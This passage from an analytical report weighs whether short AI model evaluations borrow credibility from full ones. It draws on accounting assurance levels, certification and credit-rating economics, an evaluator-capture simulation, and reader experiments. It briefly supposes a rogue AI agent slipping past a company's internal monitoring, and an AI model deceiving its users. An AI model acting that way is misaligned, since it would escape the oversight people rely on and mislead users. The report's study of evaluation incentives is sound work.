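None of this shows agreement that shorter tests are good practice. In July 2026, an international network of public AI institutes that includes INESIA issued joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, but describes the use of test versions that need less computing as an open research question. Mougan and colleagues likewise say that the field has no settled way to weigh what an evaluation reveals against the burden it imposes.

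### Three levels of work on a company's accounts

Accountants have sold openly labelled levels of service for decades, with the audit as the highest. In the United States, the first standard for the two lower levels, compilation and review, dates from December 1978, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

| Level | What the accountant does | What the report concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Helps managers put their figures into the form of financial statements | The accountant offers no assurance |
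| Review | Questions managers and looks for figures that seem implausible | The accountant knows of no important changes that the statements need |
| Audit | Examines internal controls, assesses the risk of fraud and gathers evidence for the reported figures | In the accountant's opinion, the statements are fair in all important respects |

Suppose a furniture shop reports that it holds $200,000 of stock. In a compilation, the accountant puts that figure in the right place on the balance sheet. In a review, the accountant might ask why stock has doubled while sales have stayed flat, and consider whether the owner's answer makes sense. An auditor might go to the warehouse, count a sample of the sofas and compare them with the suppliers' invoices. If the owner has invented half the stock and has a plausible explanation, an accountant doing only a review may well miss it.

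The standards limit a compilation report to a single paragraph without headings to distinguish it from review and audit reports, as the Journal of Accountancy explains. The accountant need not be independent of the client but must disclose any lack of independence, according to Becker's *SSARS 21*.

Small firms buy the lower levels because they cost less and the people asking for the accounts will often accept them. *Audit vs. Review vs. Compilation* (Peterson, 2021) describes a lender who may ask for compiled, reviewed or audited statements. If the furniture shop's bank accepts a review, the owner has little reason to pay for an audit. The bank can ask for more when the loan is larger or the business looks shakier.

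Accounting's three levels of report are a counterexample to the claim that a trusted name must mislead when it covers both light and heavy work. The same accountant can sign all three, and each service has a distinct name but doesn't need a separate brand. But a bank chooses a level before it lends, and the profession fixes what each level involves. A reader who finds "METR evaluated the model" in a news story has neither advantage. The long survival of the three levels also shows only that people find them useful, and many readers could still confuse a review with an audit.

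### How a lower tier acquires a stigma

Economic theory gives a reason to expect buyers to trust a lower tier too little. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models sellers who choose between a demanding certifier and an easier one. Its running example is academic publishing, where researchers send a paper to a leading journal and, if the editors reject it, try a less selective one.

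Sellers in the model do not know the quality of their own products, which may be good, mediocre or so bad that nobody should buy them. Buyers refuse anything without a certificate. The demanding certifier approves only good products and keeps its rejections secret. The second-tier certifier approves both good and mediocre products. Each application takes one period, so a seller rejected by the demanding certifier can still get a second-tier certificate but reaches the market later.

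Suppose that, leaving out the terrible products, which never reach the market, there are 100 products, 60 good and 40 mediocre. Half of the sellers, with 30 good products and 20 mediocre ones, apply to the demanding certifier first. It approves the good products and rejects the mediocre ones, which then go to the second tier. The other half, with the same mix, go straight to the second tier. The second tier therefore approves 70 products, of which only 30 are good. Buyers who understand the process believe that a second-tier product has a 43% chance of being good, although 60% of all the products are.

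If r is the share of products that are good and x is the share of sellers who aim high, that belief is:

(1 − x)r ÷ (1 − xr)

With r at 0.6 and x at 0.5, this is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. This simplified case assumes that buyers never learn of rejections. In the full model, they sometimes learn of one and infer that the product is mediocre. If they heard about half of the rejections, a second-tier product with no known rejection would have a 50% chance of being good.

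The even split makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but Farhi and colleagues focus on cases where all sellers aim high or none do. To see why all might aim high, suppose buyers will pay $100 for a product they know is good and $40 for one they know is mediocre, and that a sale one period later is worth 90% as much to the seller.

If every seller went straight to the second tier, buyers would pay $76, the average value. One seller could then do better by trying the demanding certifier first. That gives a 60% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of $76 one period late, worth about $87. Every other seller has the same incentive, but once they all try the demanding certifier first, the second tier receives only rejected products and its price falls to $40. The average seller now makes $74.40, less than the $76 they would have made if they had all gone straight to the second tier.

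The stigma reinforces itself. As more sellers try the top tier first, a second-tier certificate becomes a worse sign of the product's quality, which gives sellers less reason to go straight to the second tier. Sellers' impatience can stop this. In the example, if waiting one period cut the value of a sale by about half, sellers would go straight to the second tier and it would carry no stigma.

### If certifiers had to disclose rejections

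No seller wants its rejections announced, so certifiers competing for sellers keep them secret. A demanding certifier with no competitors has an even stronger reason to do so, because secrecy encourages sellers to try it before the second tier. In the example, it could charge sellers up to $11.36 per application if it hid rejections. If it disclosed them, no seller would apply even for free, assuming, as Farhi and colleagues do, that sellers settle on whichever stable outcome is best for them.

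A law requiring sellers to disclose rejections can therefore help them, even though each would prefer to hide its own. Once buyers can identify rejected products, trying for the top tier first is worth $74.40 and going straight to the second tier is worth $76, so sellers stop trying for the top tier. In the model, such a law never makes sellers worse off.

The disclosure law may help or hurt buyers. It is meant to inform them, but when everyone uses the second tier, they can no longer tell good products from mediocre ones. In one version of the model, some buyers value the product more than others and the seller has to set a single price. If average quality is high, the seller sets a price low enough for everyone, so the keenest buyers get a bargain and the law helps buyers. If average quality is low, the seller charges a price that only the keenest will pay, which leaves them no bargain,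 and the law hurts buyers. Farhi and colleagues note that the case for disclosure would be stronger if buyers were naive, as many readers of AI evaluations may be.

An appendix to the paper comes closer to abbreviated evaluations by adding certifiers that find good products faster than the demanding certifier but make mistakes. Suppose a fast certifier rejects 10% of good products and approves 20% of mediocre ones. From the same 100 products, it approves 54 good ones and 8 mediocre ones. Buyers who know its error rates conclude that a product it approves has an 87% chance of being good, whereas the demanding certifier's approval would make them certain. The fast certifier's mistakes also reduce the stigma for products that fall short of its approval, because some of the products it rejects are good.

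Farhi and colleagues find that more competition makes quick certification more likely when certifiers try to maximise market share, and slower certification more likely when they maximise profit. Nonprofit evaluators that value access to as many developers as possible may be closer to the certifiers that maximise market share.

### How well the model fits AI evaluations

The stigma depends on buyers knowing which certifier approved a product. If the 100 products above had no labels, buyers would give each a 60% chance of being good. The second-tier products would then have borrowed credibility instead of a stigma, gaining 17 percentage points, while the products that passed the demanding certifier would lose 40.

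The tiers in the basic model also set different standards for product quality, while the AI Assurance Levels set how thoroughly the auditor investigates. A second-tier certificate in the model is always accurate about what it covers, but an AAL-1 audit can miss a serious danger. The fast certifiers in the appendix are therefore a better comparison, although buyers in that version know the error rates, and nobody has comparable figures for short AI evaluations.

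A light evaluation carries a stigma only if readers suspect that the developer had something to hide. They would have reason to if evaluators let developers hide a bad result by quietly withdrawing. But a developer may choose a light evaluation because its model is weak, because no auditor has time for more, or because a delay would be expensive. A bank that knows a small shop can't afford an audit doesn't suspect the shop of hiding something when it submits a review instead. Public rules about which models need which level of evaluation would give AI developers a similarly innocent explanation.

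METR's short tests and deep assessments come from one organisation, while the tiers in the basic model are separate certifiers. Farhi and colleagues also discuss certifiers that offer several grades, and find that these are most likely to appear when grading is cheap and sellers are impatient. They point to *Nature*, whose editors refer some papers that narrowly miss its standard to sister journals that carry its name. The American Economic Association has also launched journals alongside its flagship, the *American Economic Review*, but is careful not to describe them as a lower tier. That precedent is a reason to doubt that a respected body would label its lighter products plainly.

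Farhi and colleagues also assume that reputation or internal checks make certifiers keep to the rules they announce, though they concede that this assumption may be too strong for a certifier with several grades. In a footnote, they consider certifiers that announce a tier publicly but decide in secret whether to pay for careful reviews. If sellers expect careless reviews and all take their products to the demanding certifier first, no certifier gains by paying for careful ones. Similarly, readers of an AI evaluator's report can see the level printed on it but not the work behind it.

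## The case that evaluators protect their reputation, and when they do not

People use an evaluator's reports because they believe them, and an evaluator that loses the public's trust has little else to offer. One careless evaluation, if it came to light, could therefore harm the evaluator far more than the saved effort helped it. On this view, a respected name on an abbreviated evaluation is a good reason for confidence, because the most respected evaluators have the most to lose.

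Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have long defended themselves this way. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, quote Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice-president of Moody's, who said that preserving its track record was the agency's "bread and butter". The economists Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, also argue that concern for reputation keeps ratings sound, and they reject the common account that ratings lost their value once borrowers began to pay for them. Whether that concern is strong enough depends on how much an evaluator would lose if people discovered an unsound evaluation, and how likely they are to discover it.

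### The price of honesty

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a firm will keep promises that no court enforces. They assumed that managers care only about money, and that when a firm cheats one customer, every other customer knows by the next period and stops trusting it.

Even when punishment is this swift, a firm stays honest only if its price is far enough above its costs that the profit from future customers exceeds the one-time gain from cheating, as in Rasmusen's $155 example. Klein and Leffler trace this point to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers had to trust them with precious materials.

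Customers in this model always discover cheating. If they only sometimes do, cutting corners pays when:

saving > chance of exposure × future profit lost

If an evaluator could save $500,000 by skipping most of a test, with a 5% chance of being caught, honesty pays only if exposure would cost it at least $10 million in future profit, since 5% of $10 million is $500,000. Discounting raises that threshold. If exposure would come five years later and the interest rate is 10%, a $10 million loss would be worth only $6.2 million today, so the evaluator would need $16.1 million at stake.

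| Chance of exposure | Profit that must be at stake if exposure is immediate | If exposure comes after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| 5% | $10 million | $16.1 million |
| 0.5% | $100 million | $161 million |

An evaluator can lose its reputation only once, so skimping on many tests can be more tempting than skimping on one. With $11 million at stake and a 5% chance of exposure per test, the evaluator would not skimp on a single test, because it would save $500,000 but expect to lose $550,000. If it skimped on ten tests before any failure surfaced, it would save $5 million. The chance that at least one of the ten came to light would be about 40%, for an expected loss of $4.4 million.

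Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know which firm made the product and that a disgraced firm cannot start again under a new name. Both assumptions can fail in AI. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes omit the names of outside testers. An anonymous tester risks very little by doing careless work, because any damage to reputation falls on outside testers in general. The staff of a discredited evaluator can also move to a new organisation or to an AI company.

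A more basic problem is that in this model, cheating means delivering less than the firm promised. An evaluator that reports ten days of testing and did ten days has kept its promise, even if most readers imagine months of work. Concern for its reputation gives it good reason to state the limits of its work, since it can point to them if something goes wrong, but much less reason to correct people who ignore them. That concern may therefore prevent fraud while still letting abbreviated evaluations borrow a good deal of credibility from full ones.

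### When a good rating pays more than a good name

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models both the temptation to inflate a rating and the penalty for doing so. A rating agency examines an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Its analysis is informative but sometimes wrong. The company selling the investment, called the issuer, sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it decides to publish the rating. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so an agency whose analysis points to a bad investment can either report that and earn nothing or call the investment good and collect a fee.

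The agency inflates the rating when the fee is larger than the expected cost to its reputation. Its reputation suffers only if the investment defaults, and in the model good investments never default. Suppose the agency's analysis is right 80% of the time and a quarter of bad investments default. An investment that looks bad then has a 20% chance of defaulting. If a default would cost the agency $10 million in future profit, the expected cost of inflating the rating is $2 million. In a boom, when only 5% of bad investments default, the chance falls to 4% and the expected cost to $400,000, so a $500,000 fee that was too small before is now enough.

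The result depends on some investors taking ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest pension fund managers as an example, because their pay may hardly depend on how the investments turn out. Sophisticated investors know when the agency has reason to inflate a rating and pay nothing extra for an inflated one, so inflation is profitable only if there are enough trusting investors. Booms bring more trusting investors and fewer defaults that could expose the agency, so it has the most reason to inflate ratings when confidence is highest. Large or repeat clients also increase the temptation.

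Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default, investors can tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, though they concede that this is somewhat extreme. This assumption favors the reputation argument, because an agency that can plausibly blame bad luck has less to fear.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models investors who do not know whether a rating agency is committed to honesty or honest only when honesty is profitable. A good record makes them more confident in the agency, which can then charge more for a high rating. An opportunistic agency can build trust with accurate ratings and later exploit it by issuing inflated ones, which produces cycles of confidence and abuse.

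Mathis and colleagues find that reputation restrains a rating agency only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates its ratings every time. The result depends on high ratings earning the agency more than low ones. In the model, a project with a low rating does not go ahead, so the agency earns no fee. Under these conditions, a very good reputation is a warning sign, because that is when the agency gains the most from inflating ratings.

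A rating can also be valuable to people who do not believe it. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) describes the legal scholar Frank Partnoy's "regulatory licence" view, that agencies mainly sell issuers a way to satisfy regulations. In 1936, for example, a US regulator required national banks to buy only bonds that at least two rating manuals had classed as investment grade. An issuer that wanted to sell to banks then needed the grade whether or not it was informative. Jeon and Lovo note that the largest agencies stayed very powerful after the financial crisis had ruined their reputations, which is hard to explain with the reputation argument.

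Opp, Opp and Harris, in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model an agency whose ratings both inform investors and determine how regulators treat them. When regulations favour highly rated securities, more securities get high ratings. Ratings may become more or less informative, depending on the size of the advantage. If it is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and inflates its ratings, because investors will buy the securities for their regulatory benefit. The White House accord commits companies to hire an auditor but attaches no benefit to a favourable report. A future law that let developers release a model only after a pass would make the pass valuable to them regardless of what it revealed about safety.

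### Honest evaluators and selected results

Published ratings can be misleading even if every agency is honest. In ratings shopping, a seller gets several assessments and publishes only the favourable ones. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show how this inflates published ratings when agencies' errors are as likely to be too low as too high.

If two agencies each estimate the value of an asset worth $100, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about $2, the higher estimate will average $101.1. For a more complex asset, with a standard deviation of about $10, it will average $105.6. Adding a third agency raises the average highest estimate to $108.5. Greater complexity and more competition both give the seller a better choice of ratings, even though no agency has become less honest.

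In the model, the seller of a simple asset publishes both ratings. The two are nearly the same, and the second reassures investors, who pay more when they face less risk. Beyond a certain level of complexity, the seller earns more by hiding the lower rating. Sellers may even make an asset more complex to get a wider spread of ratings. But investors largely ignore ratings of extremely complex assets, so another rating is hardly worth buying.

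Ratings shopping raises prices only if investors fail to notice it. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that investors could reasonably have missed it in the years before the crisis, because their experience came from simpler assets, for which ratings had been unbiased. Readers of AI evaluations could make the same mistake if they learned to trust an evaluator on standard tests and then extended that trust to its verdict on something harder to measure, such as whether a model would deceive its users. Evaluators are more likely to disagree about such questions, so a developer that could choose which results to publish would gain more from that choice. No evaluator's record would suffer, so none would have a reason to change its conduct.

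### A second reputation, with the client

Certifiers depend on the sellers they judge as well as on the buyers who read their verdicts. Frenkel's *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015) models an agency that wants a public reputation for credibility among investors and a private one for leniency among issuers. The private reputation matters when there are few issuers, because the same ones keep coming back and inflating a rating can win their future business. Frenkel uses this to explain why inflation appeared in the market for mortgage-backed securities.

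Bouvard and Levy quote Mark Froeba, a former senior vice-president at Moody's, who said the company had deliberately replaced a culture of getting ratings right with one that was supposed to be "business-friendly".

In Bouvard and Levy's model, sellers pay in advance, whatever the verdict, which removes the most obvious temptation. The certifier still does best with a moderate reputation for accuracy. An example with 50 sellers of good products and 50 sellers of bad ones shows why. A good product is worth $60 to its owner and $100 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and applying for a certificate costs $5.

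- If the certifier catches 10% of bad products, a certified product is worth about $53 on average. Good sellers would rather keep theirs, and the certificate becomes worthless.
- If it catches 50%, a certified product is worth about $67. That is enough for the good sellers, while the bad ones have an even chance of passing. All 100 apply.
- If it catches 96%, a bad seller has a 4% chance of getting at most $100, which is not worth the $5. Only the 50 good sellers apply.

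The most accurate certifier has half as many customers as the mediocre one, so a certifier with a reputation for great accuracy may let its standards slip to show weaker sellers that they have a chance. The effect of competition depends on how many certifiers each seller can use. If each seller can use only one, good sellers choose the more accurate certifier and bad sellers follow them, which gives certifiers more reason to be accurate. If sellers can collect certificates from several, the certifiers share the same customers, and each has more reason to be inaccurate. Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, is more pessimistic, finding that competition makes a good reputation less valuable without reducing the immediate gain from lying.

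A certifier can also care too much about looking right. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings* argues that caring about reputation is different from caring about reliability. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Beatriz Mariano in which an agency wants investors to think its private information is good. If nearly everyone already expects a project to succeed, the agency ignores its own evidence and agrees with them.

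The worst dangers in AI systems may be rare, and when they are, most of a safety test's alarms can be false. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 systems are unsafe, and that a test raises an alarm for 80% of the unsafe systems and 20% of the safe ones. It raises 212 alarms, of which only 16 are correct. An evaluator that wanted only to be proved right would call all 212 flagged systems safe and be right 92% of the time. The public would be better off if the evaluator reported the alarms and asked for deeper tests.

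New certifiers have a related problem. In Jeon and Lovo's own model, a patient agency with no competitors can tell the truth and build its record over time. A new agency that has to establish itself within a fixed time is so eager to look accurate that investors cannot take its ratings at face value. A start-up evaluator with two years of funding might be in a similar position.

### What AI evaluators stand to lose

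Few companies develop the most advanced models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four, and only six signed the White House accord. An evaluator that falls out with one of them loses a large share of the developers it could evaluate, and Frenkel expects a private reputation for leniency to matter in this situation. In AI, an evaluator could be lenient without reporting anything false. Developers might come to see it as easy to work with because it accepts two weeks for an evaluation when it wanted ten, or agrees to leave a subject out.

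Failures are also rare or hard to trace. Elamin argues in *Believe Only What You See* that this is why credit rating agencies did better with ordinary bonds than with structured finance, which repackages many loans into new securities. In Elamin's model, an agency never reveals what it knows if nobody can verify its ratings. If there is any chance of verification, a sufficiently patient agency tells the truth. The table above shows how much patience or profit this requires when the chance is small.

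An evaluator's mistakes are more likely to be exposed for some claims than for others. If it declares a model incapable of some task, users may soon get the model to do it, and anyone can compare their results with the evaluator's statement. The evaluator's concern for its reputation is therefore a fairly good reason to trust this kind of claim. But outsiders cannot test a claim that a company's internal monitoring would catch a rogue AI agent, and even if the monitoring is poor, a disaster that reveals this may never happen. The reputation argument is weakest for claims like this, which also require the deepest access to check.

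An evaluator can run a basic test on a public model without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to read internal records or interview staff. So the more thorough the evaluation, the more the evaluator depends on the company it is judging, and the more it may lose from a harsh report.

The evaluator depends even more on the developer when the developer pays it. An audit firm could lose future fees if the public stops trusting it, but the developer decides whether to hire it again. By the logic of Mathis and colleagues, a firm that earns most of its income from other work, such as auditing accounts, should be more careful than one that relies on AI safety checks, because a bad report would put its main business at risk. Cabral likewise finds that firms protect a name when most of its profit comes from elsewhere. Small specialist firms may therefore have the weakest incentives to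 be careful, despite knowing the most about AI.

Charities that take no fees seem to avoid much of this problem. METR, for instance, accepts no payment for its evaluations, so a favourable report earns it nothing directly. When a charity saves the $500,000 by doing less, no owner keeps the money. Its staff may also have joined because they fear what AI could do, and Klein and Leffler's assumption that managers put no value on honesty for its own sake fits such people poorly. These are good reasons to expect less deliberate inflation from charities than from firms paid by developers.

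Charities that evaluate models without charging fees still need access, and a charity that wants to influence AI companies may value access as highly as a firm values fees. Charities also have limited staff, so time saved on one evaluation can go into another that seems more important. Giving up fees removes part of the temptation to do poor work, but it also removes part of the penalty, because a charity has no profits to lose. It can lose grants, staff and the attention of officials, but only if its donors and readers notice the poor work. A charity whose donors study its methods is therefore under more pressure than one whose donors see only that it has tested the latest models.

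Evaluators do not seem to think reputation is enough. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

### A simulated market with a captured evaluator

Dave and colleagues also built a simulation of the market for AI evaluations. It contains six fictional developers, one evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. It usually runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator publishes benchmark scores, which customers and funders use to choose between developers. Customers' satisfaction depends on what the models can do, so the simulation can measure how far a score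 overstates a model's value to them.

The main study examines whether benchmarks work better when their questions are secret. An appendix covers evaluator capture, where an evaluator's dependence on the developers it judges makes its results less useful to everyone else. In this version, the evaluator becomes a company and earns money from developers and funders. Developers can pay to submit up to ten versions of a model per round and keep the best score. Paying developers also learn much of how new benchmarks will be scored, and some receive extra money from a parent company for submissions.

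Meta has already used multiple submissions. Before releasing Llama 4, it privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. This has the same effect as rating shopping, except that the developer chooses among its own models rather than among evaluators. With ten equally good versions and normally distributed random error, the best score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations too high.

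Dave and colleagues ran the comparison in 30 pairs of runs where the developers and other decision-makers followed fixed rules, and in two more pairs where language models made the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders. With fixed rules, the index of market concentration, which runs from near zero to one for a monopoly, rose by 0.041 under capture, but a change that large would appear by chance about one time in five. With language models deciding, the index fell by an average of 0.029. Dave and colleagues say that neither effect is established.

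In both language-model runs, capture widened the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction, by 0.011 and 0.008. One developer, Apex, gained an average of eight percentage points of market share while cutting safety's share of its budget by about two points. It seems to have won customers by using the extra submissions and early information well. Critics of captured evaluators would expect this pattern, but two runs give only some indication of the effect's direction and very little of its size.

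The simulation's design has limits that more runs would not fix. Capture changes several things at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of multiple submissions from that of early information. Dave and colleagues chose many of the numbers themselves, including how much each benchmark depends on each ability, and they made the early information valuable enough for its effect to stand out. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction about any real market. Language models playing funders or regulators may also repeat patterns from their training instead of reasoning as a real institution would.

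The simulation's largest gap for the argument about reputation is that its evaluator has no reputation to lose. Customers vary in how much they trust published scores, but they do not lower that trust when the evaluator's scores turn out to be inflated, and they have no rival evaluator to turn to. The evaluator therefore loses nothing by selling advantages to developers, so the runs cannot show whether fear of losing its reputation would have stopped it.

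## Whether readers discount a lighter evaluation

Stating the limits of a short test on the first page of a report protects only readers who then trust the result less. If an evaluator's trusted name misleads people, we would expect them to give a light check about as much credit as a full one, even when they can see which it was. Defenders of labelling evaluations by level expect people to notice the label and adjust their confidence to match. The argument from reputation also depends on readers noticing how much work an evaluator did.

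Researchers have tested this mostly outside AI. They give people the same information with different descriptions of how thoroughly it was checked, then ask how much they believe it. Accounting is the closest comparison, because the same firm can provide either limited or reasonable assurance.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Many large companies publish sustainability reports on matters such as emissions and water use. US law generally does not require outside assurance of these reports, but most of the S&P 500 companies that publish them pay for it on at least part of the report. The great majority of those buy only limited assurance. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers understand how much less assurance this gives them than a full engagement would.

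The researchers recruited 117 MBA students to stand in for ordinary investors, and 110 auditors with an average of nearly nine years' experience. All participants read about Alpha, a fictional electronics manufacturer under pressure to use less fresh water, and saw an extract from its sustainability report showing that it had beaten its target. Some then read an auditor's report giving reasonable assurance. Others read one giving limited assurance, which stated that the auditor had done substantially less work and was offering no opinion. Participants rated how sure they were that the water disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

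| Average confidence, from 1 to 11 | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |

The students discounted limited assurance, the lighter check, by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The auditors discounted it by about 0.9 standard deviations. Both groups had nearly the same confidence in reasonable assurance, so they disagreed almost entirely about limited assurance. If the auditors' answers show how much confidence the work supports, the students gave limited assurance about 0.7 points too much credibility on this scale.

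The students judged the full check about right but lowered their score for the light one by roughly half as much as they should have. They match neither of the simple readers in the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems. Readers who assumed every check was full would have scored both reports at about 7.4, and readers who could not tell the two apart would have given both a middling score.

Participants had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before giving their ratings, and anyone who got one wrong received feedback and tried again. Readers of real reports rarely get this kind of check. The half-sized discount therefore came from people who knew which level they were looking at, which suggests that readers can notice a label without fully understanding it.

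The evidence that readers discount a limited report is stronger than the evidence that students discount it less than auditors do. Bhaskar and colleagues report a 4.2% probability that chance alone would make the students' discount smaller than the auditors' by this much, but they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test gives about 8%. The simpler comparison, between students and auditors who both read the limited report, gives 4.0% on a two-tailed test. The study had about 60 people in each group, and a repeat would need about 120 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

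The auditors' answers are also an imperfect benchmark. Nobody measured how often limited assurance misses errors, so the answers are expert opinion, and Bhaskar and colleagues present them as a description of what auditors believe. The auditors imagined that their own firm had done the work, while the students imagined that they might invest in the company. The accounting firm KPMG supported the research with a grant, and accounting firms would benefit if companies moved up to reasonable assurance. But the result also reflects poorly on limited assurance, the product they mostly sell now.

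The experiment also gives weak evidence of the stigma that Farhi and colleagues predict for lower tiers. The students rated Alpha's managers slightly less credible when the managers had chosen limited assurance (about 6.2 against 6.7), though a gap that small could easily be chance. The auditors made no such inference, perhaps because they know that nearly every company buys the lower level.

Earlier experiments also found that people notice the level of assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues cite four, published between 2003 and 2021, in which readers had more confidence in information with reasonable assurance than in information with limited assurance. One of these, Hoang and Trotman (2021), found that investors also valued the company more highly, but the effect disappeared when the researchers prompted them to judge its financial and non-financial performance separately. None of the four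 compared readers with auditors, so they cannot show whether readers discounted limited assurance enough.

Research on ordinary financial accounts goes back further but concerns full audits. Since the 1970s, researchers have found that investors expect more from an audit than auditors think it provides, and a 2022 study by Heltzer and colleagues suggests the gap is closing as investors learn. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, nobody had previously measured this gap for limited assurance of any kind.

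### Whether the assurer's identity changes the result

Borrowed credibility also requires the assurer's name to matter. *Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) tested the nearest thing to this, the assurer's profession, on MBA and doctoral business students in Egypt. It described a fictional renewable energy company whose report was assured by either an audit firm or another kind of firm. Each student saw only one type of assurer, and judged the company first with limited assurance and then with reasonable assurance.

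Students reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance with both types of assurer. For instance, when asked how far they would rely on the company's information, students in the audit firm group gave an average score of 6.04 with limited assurance and 7.56 with reasonable assurance. The type of assurer made no significant difference at either level. Students also reacted better to reasonable assurance from the non-audit firm than to limited assurance from the audit firm, and the paper presents this as evidence that the level of assurance matters more than who provides it.

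Three features of the design weaken that conclusion. The students all saw limited assurance first, so reasonable assurance always had the advantage of following something weaker. Putting the levels side by side also made the contrast obvious, whereas someone reading about an AI model usually sees only one evaluation. The final groups had only 25 and 23 people, enough to detect a very large effect of the assurer's profession but not a modest one.

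The study's most informative result may be how many responses the researchers excluded. They dropped 39 of 87 (45%) because the students had misidentified the level of assurance, even though the materials began by explaining the terms. The students as a group had more business training than most of the public. If the researchers had kept those 39 responses, and those students had not distinguished between the levels, the average discount would have been little more than half as large.

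If a trusted name masked the depth of the work, readers would distinguish less between the two levels when an audit firm signed the report. The Egyptian results lean the other way: the difference between levels was clearer for the audit firm than for its rival. But a gap between two small groups is weak evidence, and "an audit firm" identifies only a profession, without the record or fame of a particular name.

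Older studies disagree about whether the type of assurer affects credibility. According to the Egyptian paper, Hodge and colleagues (2009) and Pflugrath and colleagues (2011) found that audit firms lend more credibility than other assurers, while Birkey and colleagues (2016) found little effect. The paper also cites two reviews, by Venter and Krasodomska (2024) and Delgado Sánchez and colleagues (2026), which conclude that the evidence on the type of assurer is unsettled and that the level of assurance often matters more.

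Real assurance reports can be harder to read than the ones in these experiments. Sheldon (2016), in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*, notes that accountants issue hybrid reports, which give reasonable assurance on some of a company's disclosures and limited assurance on others. A reader who remembers only that the accountant signed the report won't know which disclosures were checked more thoroughly.

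### What a "breakthrough" drug has shown

Medicine provides a clearer test, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can give a drug an impressive label, "breakthrough therapy", on the basis of early evidence. The designation, available since 2012 for drugs that treat serious conditions, gives the manufacturer more guidance, attention from senior officials and a faster review.

To qualify, a drug needs preliminary clinical evidence that it substantially improves on existing treatments. This is stricter than the FDA's "fast track" route, which requires only the potential to improve on them. *Innovation in Oncology Drug Development* explains that the preliminary evidence is still generally not enough for full approval. The evidence may also be a surrogate outcome, a measurement researchers expect to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer drug can qualify because it shrinks tumours,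 before anyone knows whether patients live longer.

A breakthrough drug still needs approval before doctors can prescribe it in the usual way. But under a separate route, accelerated approval, that decision can also rest on a surrogate, with further studies to follow. AJMC's *Do Breakthrough Therapies Need More Rigorous Evaluation* summarises a study of approved breakthrough drugs in which all of the accelerated approvals and 64.3% of the others came with a requirement for studies after the drug went on sale.

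Ordinary approval also guarantees less than many people assume. It means the FDA has judged that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms for a particular use. The manufacturer may have tested the drug only against a placebo, or in some cases without a control group, so approval does not mean the drug works as well as the alternatives.

Whether breakthrough drugs turn out to be better is a separate question. *Special FDA designations for drug development* describes conflicting results, including one sample of nine cancer drugs with high clinical benefit and another of 58 drugs in which the designation made no significant difference to tumour response or to how long patients went without their disease getting worse. A patient who hopes that a breakthrough drug is superior may be right, but it would be a mistake to think this has already been proved.

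### How the public and professionals read the word

Krishnamurti, Woloshin and colleagues (*A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language*, 2015) gave members of the public one of five short descriptions of a newly approved drug for lung cancer that had spread. In all five, the drug had shrunk tumours in about half of patients, for about seven months, with side effects such as nausea. One description contained only these facts, another also described the drug as "promising", and a third described it as a "breakthrough". The last two used "breakthrough" with a warning that continued approval "may be" (in one) or "is" (in the other) contingent on further trials.

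About 11% of people who read only the facts about a drug thought it was very or completely effective, according to The Rheumatologist. Adding either "promising" or "breakthrough" raised this to about 25%. Among those who read "breakthrough" without a warning, 31% wrongly believed that the drug was proven to save lives, compared with 10% to 16% of those who also saw a one-sentence warning.

The word "promising" has no official standing, yet it raised belief about as much as the FDA's formal label. The trial is strong evidence that favourable wording influences lay readers, but weaker evidence that they were responding to official status. Its exact size is uncertain because the registry entry, Dartmouth Health's *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*, describes a sample of 600 but lists 458 people as enrolled. Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, and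 none of them faced a real decision about cancer treatment.

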